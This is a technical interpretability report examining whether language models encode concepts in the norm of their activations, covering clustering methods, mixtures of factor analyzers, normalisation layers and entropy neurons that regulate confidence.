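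Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the code suits recall in forward or reverse order but not access to arbitrary items. To read the sixth token, a decoder has to find and remove the first five, and an error in any of them carries over to the tokens after it. This procedure suits repeating a list in order, but a language model may need any of its stored facts, in an order that depends on the text.

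Numerical precision sets another limit. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. If the scales start at 1 and each is 0.4 times the previous one, the ninth is about 0.0007, so adding it to an entry that already equals 1 changes nothing after rounding. Csordás and colleagues nevertheless found that their networks learned onion codes easily in bf16, possibly because several entries of the state work together. The researchers don't know how many items such a code could hold.

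Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs, but they suspect that other gated recurrent networks, transformers and state-space models (recurrent architectures such as Mamba) could also learn onion codes. A transformer has less need for one in this task because it keeps a separate vector for every token position and can look up earlier positions through attention. If a transformer did store several items in one vector this way, normalisation would not erase the code, because it would preserve the ratios between the coefficients.

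Later work on position and memory has mostly found other geometries. *Retrievit* (2026) compared transformers with state-space models on retrieval tasks. In the state-space models, the embeddings of tokens that stand for positions formed a spiral in a low-dimensional subspace, with neighbouring positions next to each other, so they did not lie along a single direction. The transformers' embeddings had no such structure. These were embeddings of position labels, not hidden states holding several items. In *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025), a recurrent network that recalled items in sequence kept its activity on a hyper-torus, a surface formed by combining several circles, which changed shape as the network retrieved different items.

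*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) provides the most direct test in a transformer. It tested whether five attention heads that write information about token position into the residual stream encode position in the length of what they write. The correlation between length and position was at most 0.31 in absolute value. Position instead followed a smooth two-dimensional curve, so the heads encoded it as coordinates along fixed axes. This is good evidence against a simple length code in those heads, but the paper doesn't test whether a transformer stores several items at different scales along shared directions.

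The September 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues still lists the onion representation only for a GRU. Its counterexamples from language transformers are mostly circles and spirals. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) does claim that magnitude plays a role in transformers that use LayerNorm, including carrying information about a word's depth in the sentence's parse tree. That claim concerns the norm of the whole activation, not the coefficients of separate items, and the paper presents it as a working hypothesis.

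## When clustering and density models split activations by norm

Clustering algorithms and density models divide activation space into regions and describe an activation by the region it falls in, whereas probes and SAEs describe it by the directions in it. Two activations that share a direction can fall in different regions, so clustering and density models can separate concepts that differ only in magnitude. They can also separate activations whose magnitudes differ for reasons unrelated to meaning.

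### Which distances include length

K-means, a widely used clustering algorithm, divides activations into K clusters. It assigns each activation to the nearest centroid (the average of a cluster's members), recalculates the centroids, and repeats until the assignments settle. "Nearest" here means ordinary Euclidean distance. For two activations with norms r₁ and r₂ at an angle θ,

squared distance = (r₁ − r₂)² + 2r₁r₂(1 − cos θ)

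The first term depends only on the norms, and the second is zero when the directions match. Two activations, each with norm 10, that have a cosine similarity of 0.9 are √20, or about 4.5, apart, while two activations on the same ray with norms 10 and 16 are 6 apart.

Suppose that these two directions represent different concepts and that each concept occurs once at each norm, giving four activations. With two clusters, K-means looks for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance to the centroids. Grouping by direction gives a total of 36, and grouping by norm gives 35.6. K-means therefore puts the short activations in one cluster and the long ones in the other, mixing the two concepts in both. For four activations arranged like this, grouping by norm beats grouping by direction whenever

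(r₁ − r₂)² > (1 − cos θ)(r₁² + r₂²)

K-means never groups the activations by norm if the two concepts' directions are orthogonal. If the norms are 10 and 12, it groups by direction when the cosine similarity between the directions is 0.9, but by norm when it is 0.99. Concepts with similar directions are therefore the most likely to be mixed up. Using four clusters instead of two would solve the problem in this example, but real data contain far more combinations of concept and norm than there are clusters.

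Spherical K-means uses cosine similarity instead, so it ignores length and would put any two concepts that differ only in magnitude in the same cluster. *FlashHead* (2026), which describes a way to speed up a language model's output step, uses it to divide Llama-3.2's 128,256 token embeddings into 8,016 clusters. The paper justifies this choice with earlier evidence that an embedding's direction carries most of its meaning, but that evidence concerns word embeddings.

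Length can still matter indirectly, because the direction of a short vector is less reliable. An error of size 1 at right angles to a vector of length 10 turns it by about 6 degrees, but the same error turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which clusters training examples by their SAE activity, deals with this problem by setting aside the 5% of examples with the lowest norms (12,993 examples) before rescaling the vectors.

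Whether clustering splits activations by norm depends more on the distance than on the algorithm. HDBSCAN looks for dense groups of points and labels the rest as noise, and it can use a distance that depends on norm, such as Euclidean distance, or one that ignores it, such as cosine distance. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* used cosine similarity to cluster the decoder directions of SAEs. In GPT-2 Small, one cluster contained 17 latents for compass directions. In Gemma-2-2B, HDBSCAN labelled over 90% of the latents in every layer as noise. This approach can't detect magnitude coding, because a latent has the same decoder direction whatever its coefficient.

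### Separation relative to spread

A density model estimates how probable each region of activation space is. In a mixture of Gaussians, each component is a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre and a covariance matrix, C, which describes how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. The model measures distance relative to that spread. If two components have the same covariance and their centres are r₁u and r₂u, on the ray along the unit vector u, their squared separation is

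(r₁ − r₂)² · uᵀC⁻¹u

If the spread along the ray is unrelated to the spread in other directions, this equals the difference in norm divided by the standard deviation along the ray, all squared. Suppose two equally common concepts are centred at norms of 10 and 14. If the standard deviation is 1, the centres are 4 standard deviations apart, and the best dividing line misassigns about 2% of activations. If it is 4, the centres are 1 standard deviation apart, and the error rises to about 31%. The combined distribution then has a single peak, because two equally common bell curves of equal width form two peaks only when their centres are more than 2 standard deviations apart.

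The table compares the methods on the two pairs of activations from the K-means example.

| Measure of distance | Norms 10 and 10, cosine 0.9 | Norms 10 and 16, same ray |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, raw activations | 4.5 | 6 |
| Euclidean, activations rescaled to unit length | 0.45 | 0 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 4 along the ray and 1 across it | 4.4 | 1.5 |

A Gaussian mixture can therefore avoid the mistake K-means makes, if it fits the large variance along the ray. It can also detect a difference in length that this variance obscures. The variance along u that remains after predicting the position along u from every other direction is 1/(uᵀC⁻¹u). If the standard deviation along the ray is 4 but the position has a correlation of 0.97 with some other direction, the remaining standard deviation is about 1. The concepts at 10 and 14 are then about 4 standard deviations apart again.

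The formula depends only on the difference between the centres, so it also applies to a single feature's coefficient. If two concepts have coefficients of 10 and 14 along d, and every other feature has the same average for both, their centres differ by 4d, and d replaces u in the formula.

### How a component can absorb a difference in length

A full covariance matrix for a 4,096-dimensional activation has more than eight million separate entries, too many to estimate for thousands of components. A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) gives each component only a few directions of variation. The model describes an activation in component k as

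x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the component's centre, the columns of Wₖ are its directions of variation, or loadings, z says how far the activation lies along each of them, and ε is noise. The entries of z have a variance of 1, so the component's covariance is WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is the covariance of the noise.

Suppose the noise variance along u is ψ. If one loading is s·u and the others are orthogonal to u, the variance along the ray rises from ψ to s² + ψ. With a noise variance of 1, a single component centred at 12 with s = 2 has a variance of 5 along the ray. Two equally common concepts at 10 and 14 have the same total variance, with 1 from the noise and 4 from the gap between them. The component covers both concepts, and the difference in length appears only in z, whose estimated value is −0.8 at 10 and 0.8 at 14. An analyst who recorded only the component, or only which SAE latents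 were active, would miss the distinction.

Two components would fit these data slightly better than one, raising the average log-likelihood per activation (the logarithm of the probability density that the model gives an activation) by about 0.17. If the noise had a standard deviation of 4 instead of 1, the improvement would be less than 0.001. Training would favour the split only if the extra component couldn't improve the fit more elsewhere.

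### Regions in Llama and Gemma

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) trained twelve MFAs on residual-stream activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They used two layers of each model, about one third and two thirds of the way through, and gave each MFA roughly 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components with ten loadings each. They trained each MFA on 100 million activations, first running k-means on a sample of 4 million to set the starting centres, then using gradient descent to adjust all the parameters to raise the likelihood.

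An MFA's final centres depend on how it is initialised. In a comparison of three methods, the final centres were 108 apart on average with K-means, 144 with random activations, and 72 with random noise. K-means gave the best fit. But if K-means splits a concept by norm, the MFA can keep that split, because gradient descent only improves the solution it starts from.

Some components were narrow, covering a particular token or word form such as "National", with loadings that separated uses such as sports leagues from government committees. Others were broad, covering a theme such as film genres. Gemma's components became mostly narrow as their number grew, while most of Llama's remained broad even with 32,000. Broad concepts often spanned several components. Of 670 components, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three, according to a language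 model's judgements of their most likely contexts.

Shafran and colleagues compared MFAs with SAEs by breaking 50 activations into parts with each method and measuring how much of the parts' total length came from interpretable parts. The average share was 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs. This measure favours MFAs because an MFA divides an activation into just two parts, a centre and an offset from it. If the centre is much longer than the offset, interpreting the centre correctly is enough for a high score. An SAE divides the activation among many latents, so it needs many of them to be interpretable to score as high.

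In Shafran and colleagues' figures, the largest MFA had a lower reconstruction error than the SAE in two of the four layers, although they write that SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately in every setting. K-means had errors 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as those of an MFA with the same number of components, so the MFA's loadings capture a good deal of structure within each region.

They also tested whether they could control the model using the parts of an MFA. In the localisation tests, an intervention must change one variable inside the model, such as the continent associated with a place, without disturbing the others. The multiple-choice test involves the position of the correct answer. The table gives accuracy in percent. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variance, and DAS is a supervised method that learns which directions to change.

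| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
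| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

These MFAs were much smaller, with 25 to 250 components, and were trained on the benchmark's own training data. On Gemma, using only the centres left accuracy almost unchanged for continent, language and country but cut it from 80% to 39% for answer position. A single factor analyzer, which doesn't divide the space into regions, matched the MFA on the three geographical variables but reached only about 35% on answer position. So the geographical results don't depend on dividing the space into regions, while the answer-position result depends on both the regions and the variation inside them.

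To test steering, Shafran and colleagues moved activations towards a component's centre and had GPT-4o-mini rate the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the component's description. The median score was about twice that of SAE latents in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at Llama's earlier layer. Prompting the model with the concept worked better than either approach, as did a supervised steering method.

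### Whether any components differ mainly in norm

Shafran and colleagues describe no rescaling of the activations, and their error figures rule out the usual kinds. If they had rescaled each activation to unit length, or to the standard size that RMSNorm produces before applying its learned weights, the average squared error per entry could not have exceeded 4, even for activations that pointed directly away from their centroids. For the later Gemma layer, the K-means error was between 6.0 and 7.6. The activations used to fit the MFAs therefore still varied in length, so the MFAs could have placed two components on one ray.

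Shafran and colleagues do not test whether their MFAs split activations by norm. They report no norms for the centres and no pairs of components with nearly the same direction and different lengths. They found nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, which combines direction and length, so the neighbours don't answer the question either. An MFA whose centres all pointed in different directions could have produced every result in the paper. The success of MFAs therefore shows that regions are a useful unit of description, but it isn't evidence that magnitude encodes concepts.

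One side experiment comes closer to the question. The standard intervention replaced an activation x with (1 − α)x + αμ, which moves it part of the way to the centre μ. On 100 components from the largest MFA for the later Gemma layer, this scored 0.24 on average, while adding a multiple of μ to x scored 0.12. Shafran and colleagues conclude that centres mainly encode absolute positions. But the two interventions are closely related, because

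(1 − α)x + αμ = (1 − α) · [x + (α/(1 − α))μ]

Moving x halfway to μ gives a vector with the same direction as x + μ and half the length. For any partial move towards μ, adding some positive multiple of μ to x gives the same direction with a larger norm. If both interventions covered the same directions, only the norm could explain the difference in scores.

The experiment doesn't establish this, because the reported scores average each component's best result over a range of strengths and don't compare results at matching directions. An effect of norm could also be explained without norm encoding a concept. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), Figliolia and Millidge point out that adding the same update turns a long residual vector less than a short one. Lengthening an activation could therefore weaken the influence of all later layers, whatever concept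 the activation represents.

The missing test would be simple to run because Shafran and colleagues released their trained MFAs. A researcher could compute the cosine similarity between each pair of component centres and the ratio of their norms. Pairs with a cosine near 1 and a norm ratio far from 1 would be candidates for magnitude coding. The researcher would then compare the contexts of the two components in each candidate pair and check whether the model treats them differently.

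### Concepts as points on a curve or in a region

If these methods found two groups of activations that shared a direction but differed in norm, the groups would represent different amounts of the same concept if concepts are directions. If concepts are instead points, the groups could represent distinct concepts, because two points on the same ray can be as distinct as any others.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, model an activation as a sum of points, each from a different manifold (a smooth, low-dimensional curve or surface). One manifold might be a circle of weekdays and another a curve of temperatures. If every manifold is a ray, each point is a multiple of a fixed direction, and the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

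They found curved arrangements for ages, dates, colours and temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the corresponding words changed smoothly. This suggests that the model uses the positions in between.

Bhalla and colleagues also showed how an SAE can divide such a curve among many latents, each active on a short stretch. They call this tiling. They tested it on artificial data made by adding points from known manifolds in 128 dimensions. The SAEs recovered whole manifolds best when about four latents were active per input. When more were active, several redundant latents shared each stretch, and latents became less specific.

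The components of a mixture can divide up a continuous quantity in the same way. Suppose a temperature feature varies between 10 and 14 along one direction. A mixture with enough components could place one at 10 and another at 14, and the most likely contexts would be about warm things for the first and hot things for the second. An analyst could easily mistake them for two separate concepts, unless an intervention showed that the values in between are meaningful, as they seem to be for the weekdays.

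Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, go further and replace directions with regions. Under their Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, an activation is a sum of mixtures, which might include one of animals, one of colours and one of textures. Each mixture is a weighted average of landmark vectors, such as "rabbit" and "cat", with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. An activation expresses "rabbit" when its animal mixture lies near the rabbit landmark, and stretching that mixture past the landmark would take it out of the animal region.

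The idea comes partly from how attention works. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from different token positions, again with non-negative weights that add up to 1, so its output lies in the convex hull of those vectors. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads. The hypothesis is named after the Minkowski sum, which is the set of all sums made by taking one point from each of several regions.

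This account allows two concepts on one ray, but not arbitrarily many. If the landmarks for A and B are at 1 and 3, they are the ends of a segment, and an activation at 2 is an equal mixture of both. Adding a landmark for "absent" at 0 makes A ambiguous, because an activation at 1 could be pure A or two parts "absent" and one part B. A landmark between two others on the same line is never identifiable from the activation alone. The same convexity prevents a linear threshold from isolating A.

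Fel and colleagues present this as a working hypothesis, based on evidence from DINOv2, a vision model. They used an SAE with 32,000 latents to look for departures from the linear view. The decoder directions overlapped more than randomly chosen ones, and the activations for a single image lay close to a smooth, low-dimensional surface. These findings are evidence against a simple collection of nearly orthogonal directions, but they don't show that DINOv2 uses magnitude to distinguish concepts that share a direction.

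### K-means around the average activation

The simplest way to find concepts as regions is to run K-means on a language model's activations and read what falls into each cluster. A researcher did this with about 25 million activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, leaving out the first token of every text. Before clustering, the researcher subtracted the mean activation from every activation and rescaled the results to unit length. K-means then divided a sample of one million into 64 clusters and, in each of five rounds, split every cluster in two, giving 2,048 clusters.

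Even the first 64 clusters were often easy to name, with some for adjectives, place names and biomedical terms. At the finest level, the word "in" fell into separate clusters when it followed a verb, appeared in a medical text or started a sentence. A language model could tell the top 20 examples of one of the 64 clusters from a random mixture about 97% of the time, compared with 79% for the latents of an SAE with 65,536 entries. But the comparison was uneven, because the 20 examples were chosen from about 161,000 for each cluster and only about 39 for each SAE latent.

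This procedure discards an activation's distance from the average, not its original length. Suppose the average activation is (8, 10). The activations (0, 10) and (0, 16) point in the same direction, but subtracting the average turns them into (−8, 0) and (−8, 6), which point 37 degrees apart, so K-means can separate them. The activations (0, 10) and (−8, 10) originally point 39 degrees apart, but subtracting the average turns them into (−8, 0) and (−16, 0), which become identical when scaled to unit length.

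Clusters from Qwen could therefore include concepts that differ only in norm, and could merge others that differ in direction from the origin. Nobody could tell this from the cluster labels. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has the same limits. It prepares activations the same way but uses a different algorithm, which compares each activation with stored examples and stores it as a new example if none is close enough.

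In the Qwen experiment, the researcher also changed the activation at the end of a prompt so that its direction from the average matched that of a cluster's centroid, while its distance from the average stayed the same. When the prompt ended at "import java", switching to the direction for the package name "org" made the model continue with the names of "org" packages. Changing the direction was enough to change the output in that case. The intervention didn't test the effect of distance, because the distance never changed.

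*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) shows why subtracting the average activation is justified when that average has a large norm. Without subtraction, all K-means centroids contain the same large offset and lie in a narrow cone, so their cosine similarities are close to 1 even if the clusters have little in common. The offset doesn't change which clusters K-means forms from the raw activations, because it cancels out of every Euclidean distance.

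### Splits that come from position, frequency or format

A cluster of unusually long activations can have nothing to do with meaning. The best-known example is the first token of a text, which many transformers give a very large norm. Suppose its norm is 1,000 in every text of 512 tokens, and all the other activations have a norm of 30. If K-means placed the first tokens in a cluster centred near the others, they would add almost 2,000 to the average squared error per activation. All the other activations together would add only about 900 with a centroid at the origin, and less with a better one. K-means will therefore give the first tokens their own cluster before it separates much else.

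Removing that token is a common precaution. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) did so in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* before comparing descriptions of depressive symptoms in Gemma-3-27B. In a pilot, texts from one questionnaire formed a separate group regardless of their clinical content because they were bullet-point lists, so the researchers had a language model rewrite every text as continuous prose about a third person. Clustering on unit vectors might not have solved this problem, because format can change an activation's direction as well as its length.

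Frequency is harder to control. Fel and colleagues found that rarely active latents in DINOv2 tended to have larger coefficients when active than frequently active ones did. If a language model followed the same pattern, activations for a rare word and its common synonym could have different norms, and K-means could separate them by rarity.

Norms also differ between layers, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Figliolia and Millidge note that even an update orthogonal to the stream increases its norm. An analysis that pooled activations from several layers could therefore sort them by depth. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) detects harmful prompts using angles instead of Euclidean distances, partly because of this growth and partly because it assumes that norm reflects only how intense a concept is. This report examines that assumption, which an angular method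 cannot test because it ignores norm.

### Clustering before and after normalisation

Clustering the same activations twice, once as they are and once after dividing each by its norm, can show whether norm produced a split. In the example with four activations, the raw activations cluster by norm and the rescaled ones cluster by concept. This change shows that norm caused the first grouping, but not that norm carried meaning. Here it carried none, because both concepts occurred at both norms.

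Zhu and colleagues made a related comparison with known groups, using 51 texts about mood, bodily symptoms or suicidality. They measured the distances between texts in four ways, each with raw and with unit-length activations. For every layer, they computed the ratio of variation between groups to variation within groups. This ratio does not depend on the overall scale of the distances, so results for raw and rescaled activations are comparable. They ignored layers where some groups were significantly more spread out than others, because a difference in spread can be mistaken for a difference in position. After this comparison, they chose raw activations for the rest of their analysis. A better score with raw activations would still be weak evidence of magnitude coding, because two of the four distances average all the tokens in a text, and activations with larger norms count for more in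 a raw average.

For unlabelled clusters, the outcome of the check determines what to examine next.

| What happens to two raw clusters after rescaling | Likely reason for the split | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| They stay separate | Direction distinguishes them | Compare coefficients feature by feature |
| They merge, and one consists mainly of early or rare tokens | Position or frequency affects the norm | Repeat with matched tokens and positions |
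| They merge, and their contexts still differ when tokens and positions match | The norm carries information about the context | Change only the norm and observe the output |

The first row doesn't rule out magnitude coding in a single feature, because a difference in that feature's coefficient can remain after rescaling when other features are active. A difference in norm can also remain if the researcher subtracts the average before rescaling, so the check is most reliable when the researcher divides the original activations by their norms.

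K-means also gives somewhat different clusters when it starts from different random centroids. Two clusters may therefore merge after rescaling only because the starting centroids changed. Running K-means several times on the raw activations shows how often clusters merge without rescaling.

To test whether differences in norm are meaningful, a researcher can keep each activation's direction, give it the norm of another activation chosen at random, and cluster the result. If K-means still separates activations with large norms from those with small ones, the spread of the norms is enough to cause a split. If the contexts of the two clusters differed in the original data but no longer do, the original norms contained information about the context. That information could be the degree of one concept or the identity of two, and clustering stored activations cannot show which.

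## Whether a transformer can read the norm of its residual stream

A transformer can use a difference in norm to distinguish two concepts only if its later computations respond to that difference. In most current transformers, a normalisation layer rescales the residual stream before every attention block, every MLP block (a feed-forward network that works on each token position separately) and the final output step. So no block responds directly to the norm of the whole vector, but the norm still determines how far each block's output can change the vector's direction.

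### What normalisation removes

RMSNorm, which Llama models use, divides an activation by the root mean square of its d entries:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / √(‖h‖²/d + ε)

The learned gain g multiplies each entry separately, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean m of the entries, divides by their standard deviation s and adds a learned shift b:

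LayerNorm(h) = g ⊙ (h − m) / √(s² + ε) + b

Doubling h doubles m, s and the root mean square, so the factor of 2 cancels. For example, the activation (1, 3, 5, 7) has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. With a gain of 1 and no shift, LayerNorm turns both this activation and its double, (2, 6, 10, 14), into (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34).

The constant ε makes the cancellation slightly inexact. With ε at 0.00001, a common setting, doubling a vector whose root mean square is 1 changes the output by less than 0.001%. The constant only matters when the root mean square is close to √ε, or about 0.003. In GPT-2 Medium, whose residual stream vectors have 1,024 entries, that corresponds to a norm of about 0.1. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured norms of about 500 to 3,600 for the first token of a text in that model.

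Attention doesn't recover the norm, because it computes its queries, keys and values from vectors that the model has already rescaled separately at each position. The norm of an activation at one position therefore has no direct effect on other positions either. This is the strongest argument against norm-coded concepts in transformers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) concludes that the forward computation depends on direction far more than on scale, and *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that rotating part of the residual stream disrupts a model far more than shrinking it.

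Norm matters more during training. The normalisation layer gives the same output for h and 2h, so a small change to 2h has half the effect of the same change to h, and the gradient passed back through the layer is half as large. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proves that RMSNorm multiplies the size of a gradient by at most the largest gain divided by the root mean square of its input. The paper argues that very large activations may develop because they weaken gradients at tokens where gradient pressure builds up. A large norm could therefore serve a purpose in training without representing anything about the text.

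### What happens to a single coefficient

As with the rescaled inputs of an SAE, a difference in one feature's coefficient survives normalisation if other features are active, but it also changes their normalised values. Doubling only "cat" in the activation (3, 4) gives (6, 4), which points 19 degrees away from the original. After RMSNorm with a gain of 1, "cat" rises from 0.85 to 1.18, while "happy" drops from 1.13 to 0.78 even though its coefficient is still 4.

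How visible the difference remains depends on the size of the rest of the activation. If concepts A and B again have coefficients of 1 and 3 along d, and the rest of the activation is orthogonal to d with norm R, then rescaling the activation to unit length turns each coefficient c into c/√(c² + R²).

| Norm of the rest, R | A after rescaling | B after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
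| 10 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

A and B become identical only if the activation contains nothing else. When d is a small part of the activation, as it would be in a residual stream with many active features, B remains almost three times as large as A.

However, the rescaled value depends only on the ratio of R to c, so B with R = 30 gives the same value as A with R = 10. A threshold can separate the two concepts on every input only if R varies by less than a factor of three. Baroni and colleagues found that the first token's norm is typically close to ten times that of other tokens, so a threshold that works for other tokens would probably fail for the first. A transformer that encodes concepts in one feature's coefficient must therefore keep the rest of the activation fairly steady or adjust the coefficient to match it.

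### How norm affects later layers

The skip connection, which carries the old vector past each block, doesn't rescale it. In the usual pre-norm design, a block F updates the residual stream as follows:

new h = h + F(Norm(h))

The activations h and 2h have the same normalised form, so the block adds the same vector, w, to both. If w is perpendicular to h, it turns h by an angle of

arctan(‖w‖ / ‖h‖)

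Adding a vector w of length 4 perpendicular to the residual stream vector h turns h by 11.3° if h has length 20, but by only 5.7° if h has length 40. If w also has a component p along h, only the perpendicular part q turns h, and the angle is arctan(q/(‖h‖ + p)).

Two activations that shared a direction before this write now point 5.6° apart. After rescaling to unit length, the part along w is 0.20 for the shorter activation and 0.10 for the longer one, so the next block can respond to them differently. Two blocks are therefore enough to read a norm, because the first can write a fixed vector and the second can measure that vector's share of the total. After the first write, the distinction is also present in the activation's direction, where a linear probe could find it.

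The effect can build up over many blocks. Suppose 25 blocks each write a vector of length 4, all perpendicular to each other and to the original activation. Adding their sum, which has length 20, turns the shorter activation by 45° and the longer one by 27°. This assumes both activations receive the same writes. In a real model, later writes may differ once the directions differ, which could increase or reduce the gap.

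Norm thus limits how much later layers can change an activation's content, which would make it an awkward way to label concepts. A model that represented "violin" at a norm of 20 and "gravel" at 40 would also make "gravel" harder for later layers to modify, whether or not that was useful. Figliolia and Millidge note that a block can't correct for this because its input no longer contains the norm. It can only match the size of its writes to the average norm across tokens, so they are too small for unusually long activations and too large for unusually short ones.

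The same problem grows with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates that L independent writes of length 1 add up to a vector with a norm of about √L. After 64 writes the norm is about 8, so the 65th write turns the vector by only about 7°. A later block therefore has to write a longer vector to have the same effect as an early one.

Figliolia and Millidge designed a transformer, NAG, that removes this dependence on norm. It takes out the part of each write that points along the stream, then multiplies the rest by the current norm, so the new direction depends only on the old direction. NAG tracks the norm separately and uses it to set the output temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. NAG models reached a lower training loss than standard transformers, with the largest gains in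 the deepest models.

If transformers relied heavily on norm to carry content between layers, one might expect NAG to perform worse. But the design also changes the size of every write, which could more than offset any loss in performance. A model trained this way from the start could learn to store in directions whatever a standard model stores in norms. The result is good evidence that transformers can work without norm-coded concepts, but it doesn't show that standard transformers contain none.

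### A fixed component as a reference

A model could also make its norm readable by keeping one component constant. Suppose every activation has a component of 10 along a direction e, and the rest, which is orthogonal to e, has length x. After rescaling to unit length, the component along e is

10 / √(x² + 10²)

Suppose the residual stream has a component of length x along one direction and a constant component of length 10 perpendicular to it. Scaling the whole vector to unit length changes the constant component to 10/√(x² + 100). This is 0.45 when x is 20 and 0.24 when x is 40, so the next block can distinguish the two lengths with a single threshold. A bias in an earlier block could supply the constant component.

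The two full activations no longer share a direction, since they point 27° and 14° away from the content alone. A researcher could easily miss this because many analyses subtract the average activation. If the constant component makes up most of that average, the subtraction leaves vectors with lengths of about 20 and 40 on the same ray. The activations then appear to differ only in length, because the analysis has removed the component that lets the model distinguish them.

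A very large reference preserves the scale of everything else. If the constant component is 1,000, the total norm hardly varies, and lengths of 20 and 40 become about 0.02 and 0.04 after rescaling. Neel Nanda has conjectured, without measuring it, that some GPT-2 models may use a very large direction in this way. He compared this to an explanation for blob-like artefacts in images from the generator StyleGAN. Its developers suspected that a strong spike in one part of the image dominated the normalisation statistics and so let the generator control the scale of the rest. The blobs disappeared when they removed the normalisation step.

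Language models contain extremely large components, but the best-known ones, called massive activations, are poor candidates for such a reference because they occur at only a few tokens. A scale reference would have to be present at the ordinary tokens whose scale it reveals. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied massive activations in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They are extreme values in a few entries of the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks adds them and the 62nd cancels them. In between, they dominate the normalised vector so strongly that it is nearly constant, and Sun and colleagues describe them as implicit parameters of the model.

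### Neurons that lower confidence by adding norm

The best evidence that language models use normalisation concerns how they regulate confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) examines "entropy neurons" in the last MLP block. Earlier researchers had noticed these neurons because they have large output weights but seem to have little effect on the model's predictions.

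After the final normalisation, a matrix called the unembedding converts the activation into logits, one score for each possible next token. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions have almost no effect on these scores. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these dimensions, so their output has very little direct effect on the logits. But it increases the norm, so normalisation divides the rest of the activation by a larger number.

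For example, suppose an activation has length 20 and gives three tokens logits of 6, 4 and 2, which correspond to probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. If an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular component of length 15, the length rises to 25 and the logits shrink to 4.8, 3.2 and 1.6. The probabilities become about 80%, 16% and 3%, so the tokens stay in the same order but the model is less confident.

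To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's value with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, once with the LayerNorm scale free to change and once with it held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, fixing the scale made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, fixing the scale removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found similar neurons in other models, including Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

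One neuron in GPT-2 Small was especially important for repeated text, where the model can often predict the next token by copying. When Stolfo and colleagues kept the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average during the repetition, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron normally raises the loss slightly when the model's prediction is correct but reduces it when the model is confidently wrong.

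This mechanism is consistent with scale invariance. Doubling the whole final activation would leave the logits unchanged, but an entropy neuron adds a component in a new direction, which reduces the share of all the others. The added length lowers confidence, the opposite of how a feature's coefficient is usually read, but the magnitude still represents a degree. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor can't change which token has the highest score, so this mechanism alone can't switch the prediction from one concept to another.

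Baroni and colleagues tested the explanation by removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 models. They replaced the standard deviation for each activation with a fixed average, one normalisation layer at a time, and trained the model further after each step. The loss on web text was only 0.01 to 0.07 higher than in the best versions that kept LayerNorm, which had losses between 2.5 and 3.0. In the altered GPT-2 Medium, replacing the three strongest entropy neurons with their averages no longer affected the loss. The model had also become overconfident, with average entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing these neurons' effect explains only part of this change.

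*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) reports entropy neurons in four more models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, these neurons had smaller output weights than other neurons, so not all entropy neurons have the large weights found in GPT-2. The researchers gave the models false statements, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then asked for the same fact. When they fixed the entropy neurons of Phi-1.5 at their average values, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the statement nor the model's own knowledge switched to the false statement. Fixing random sets of neurons switched an average of 0.3% of these answers.

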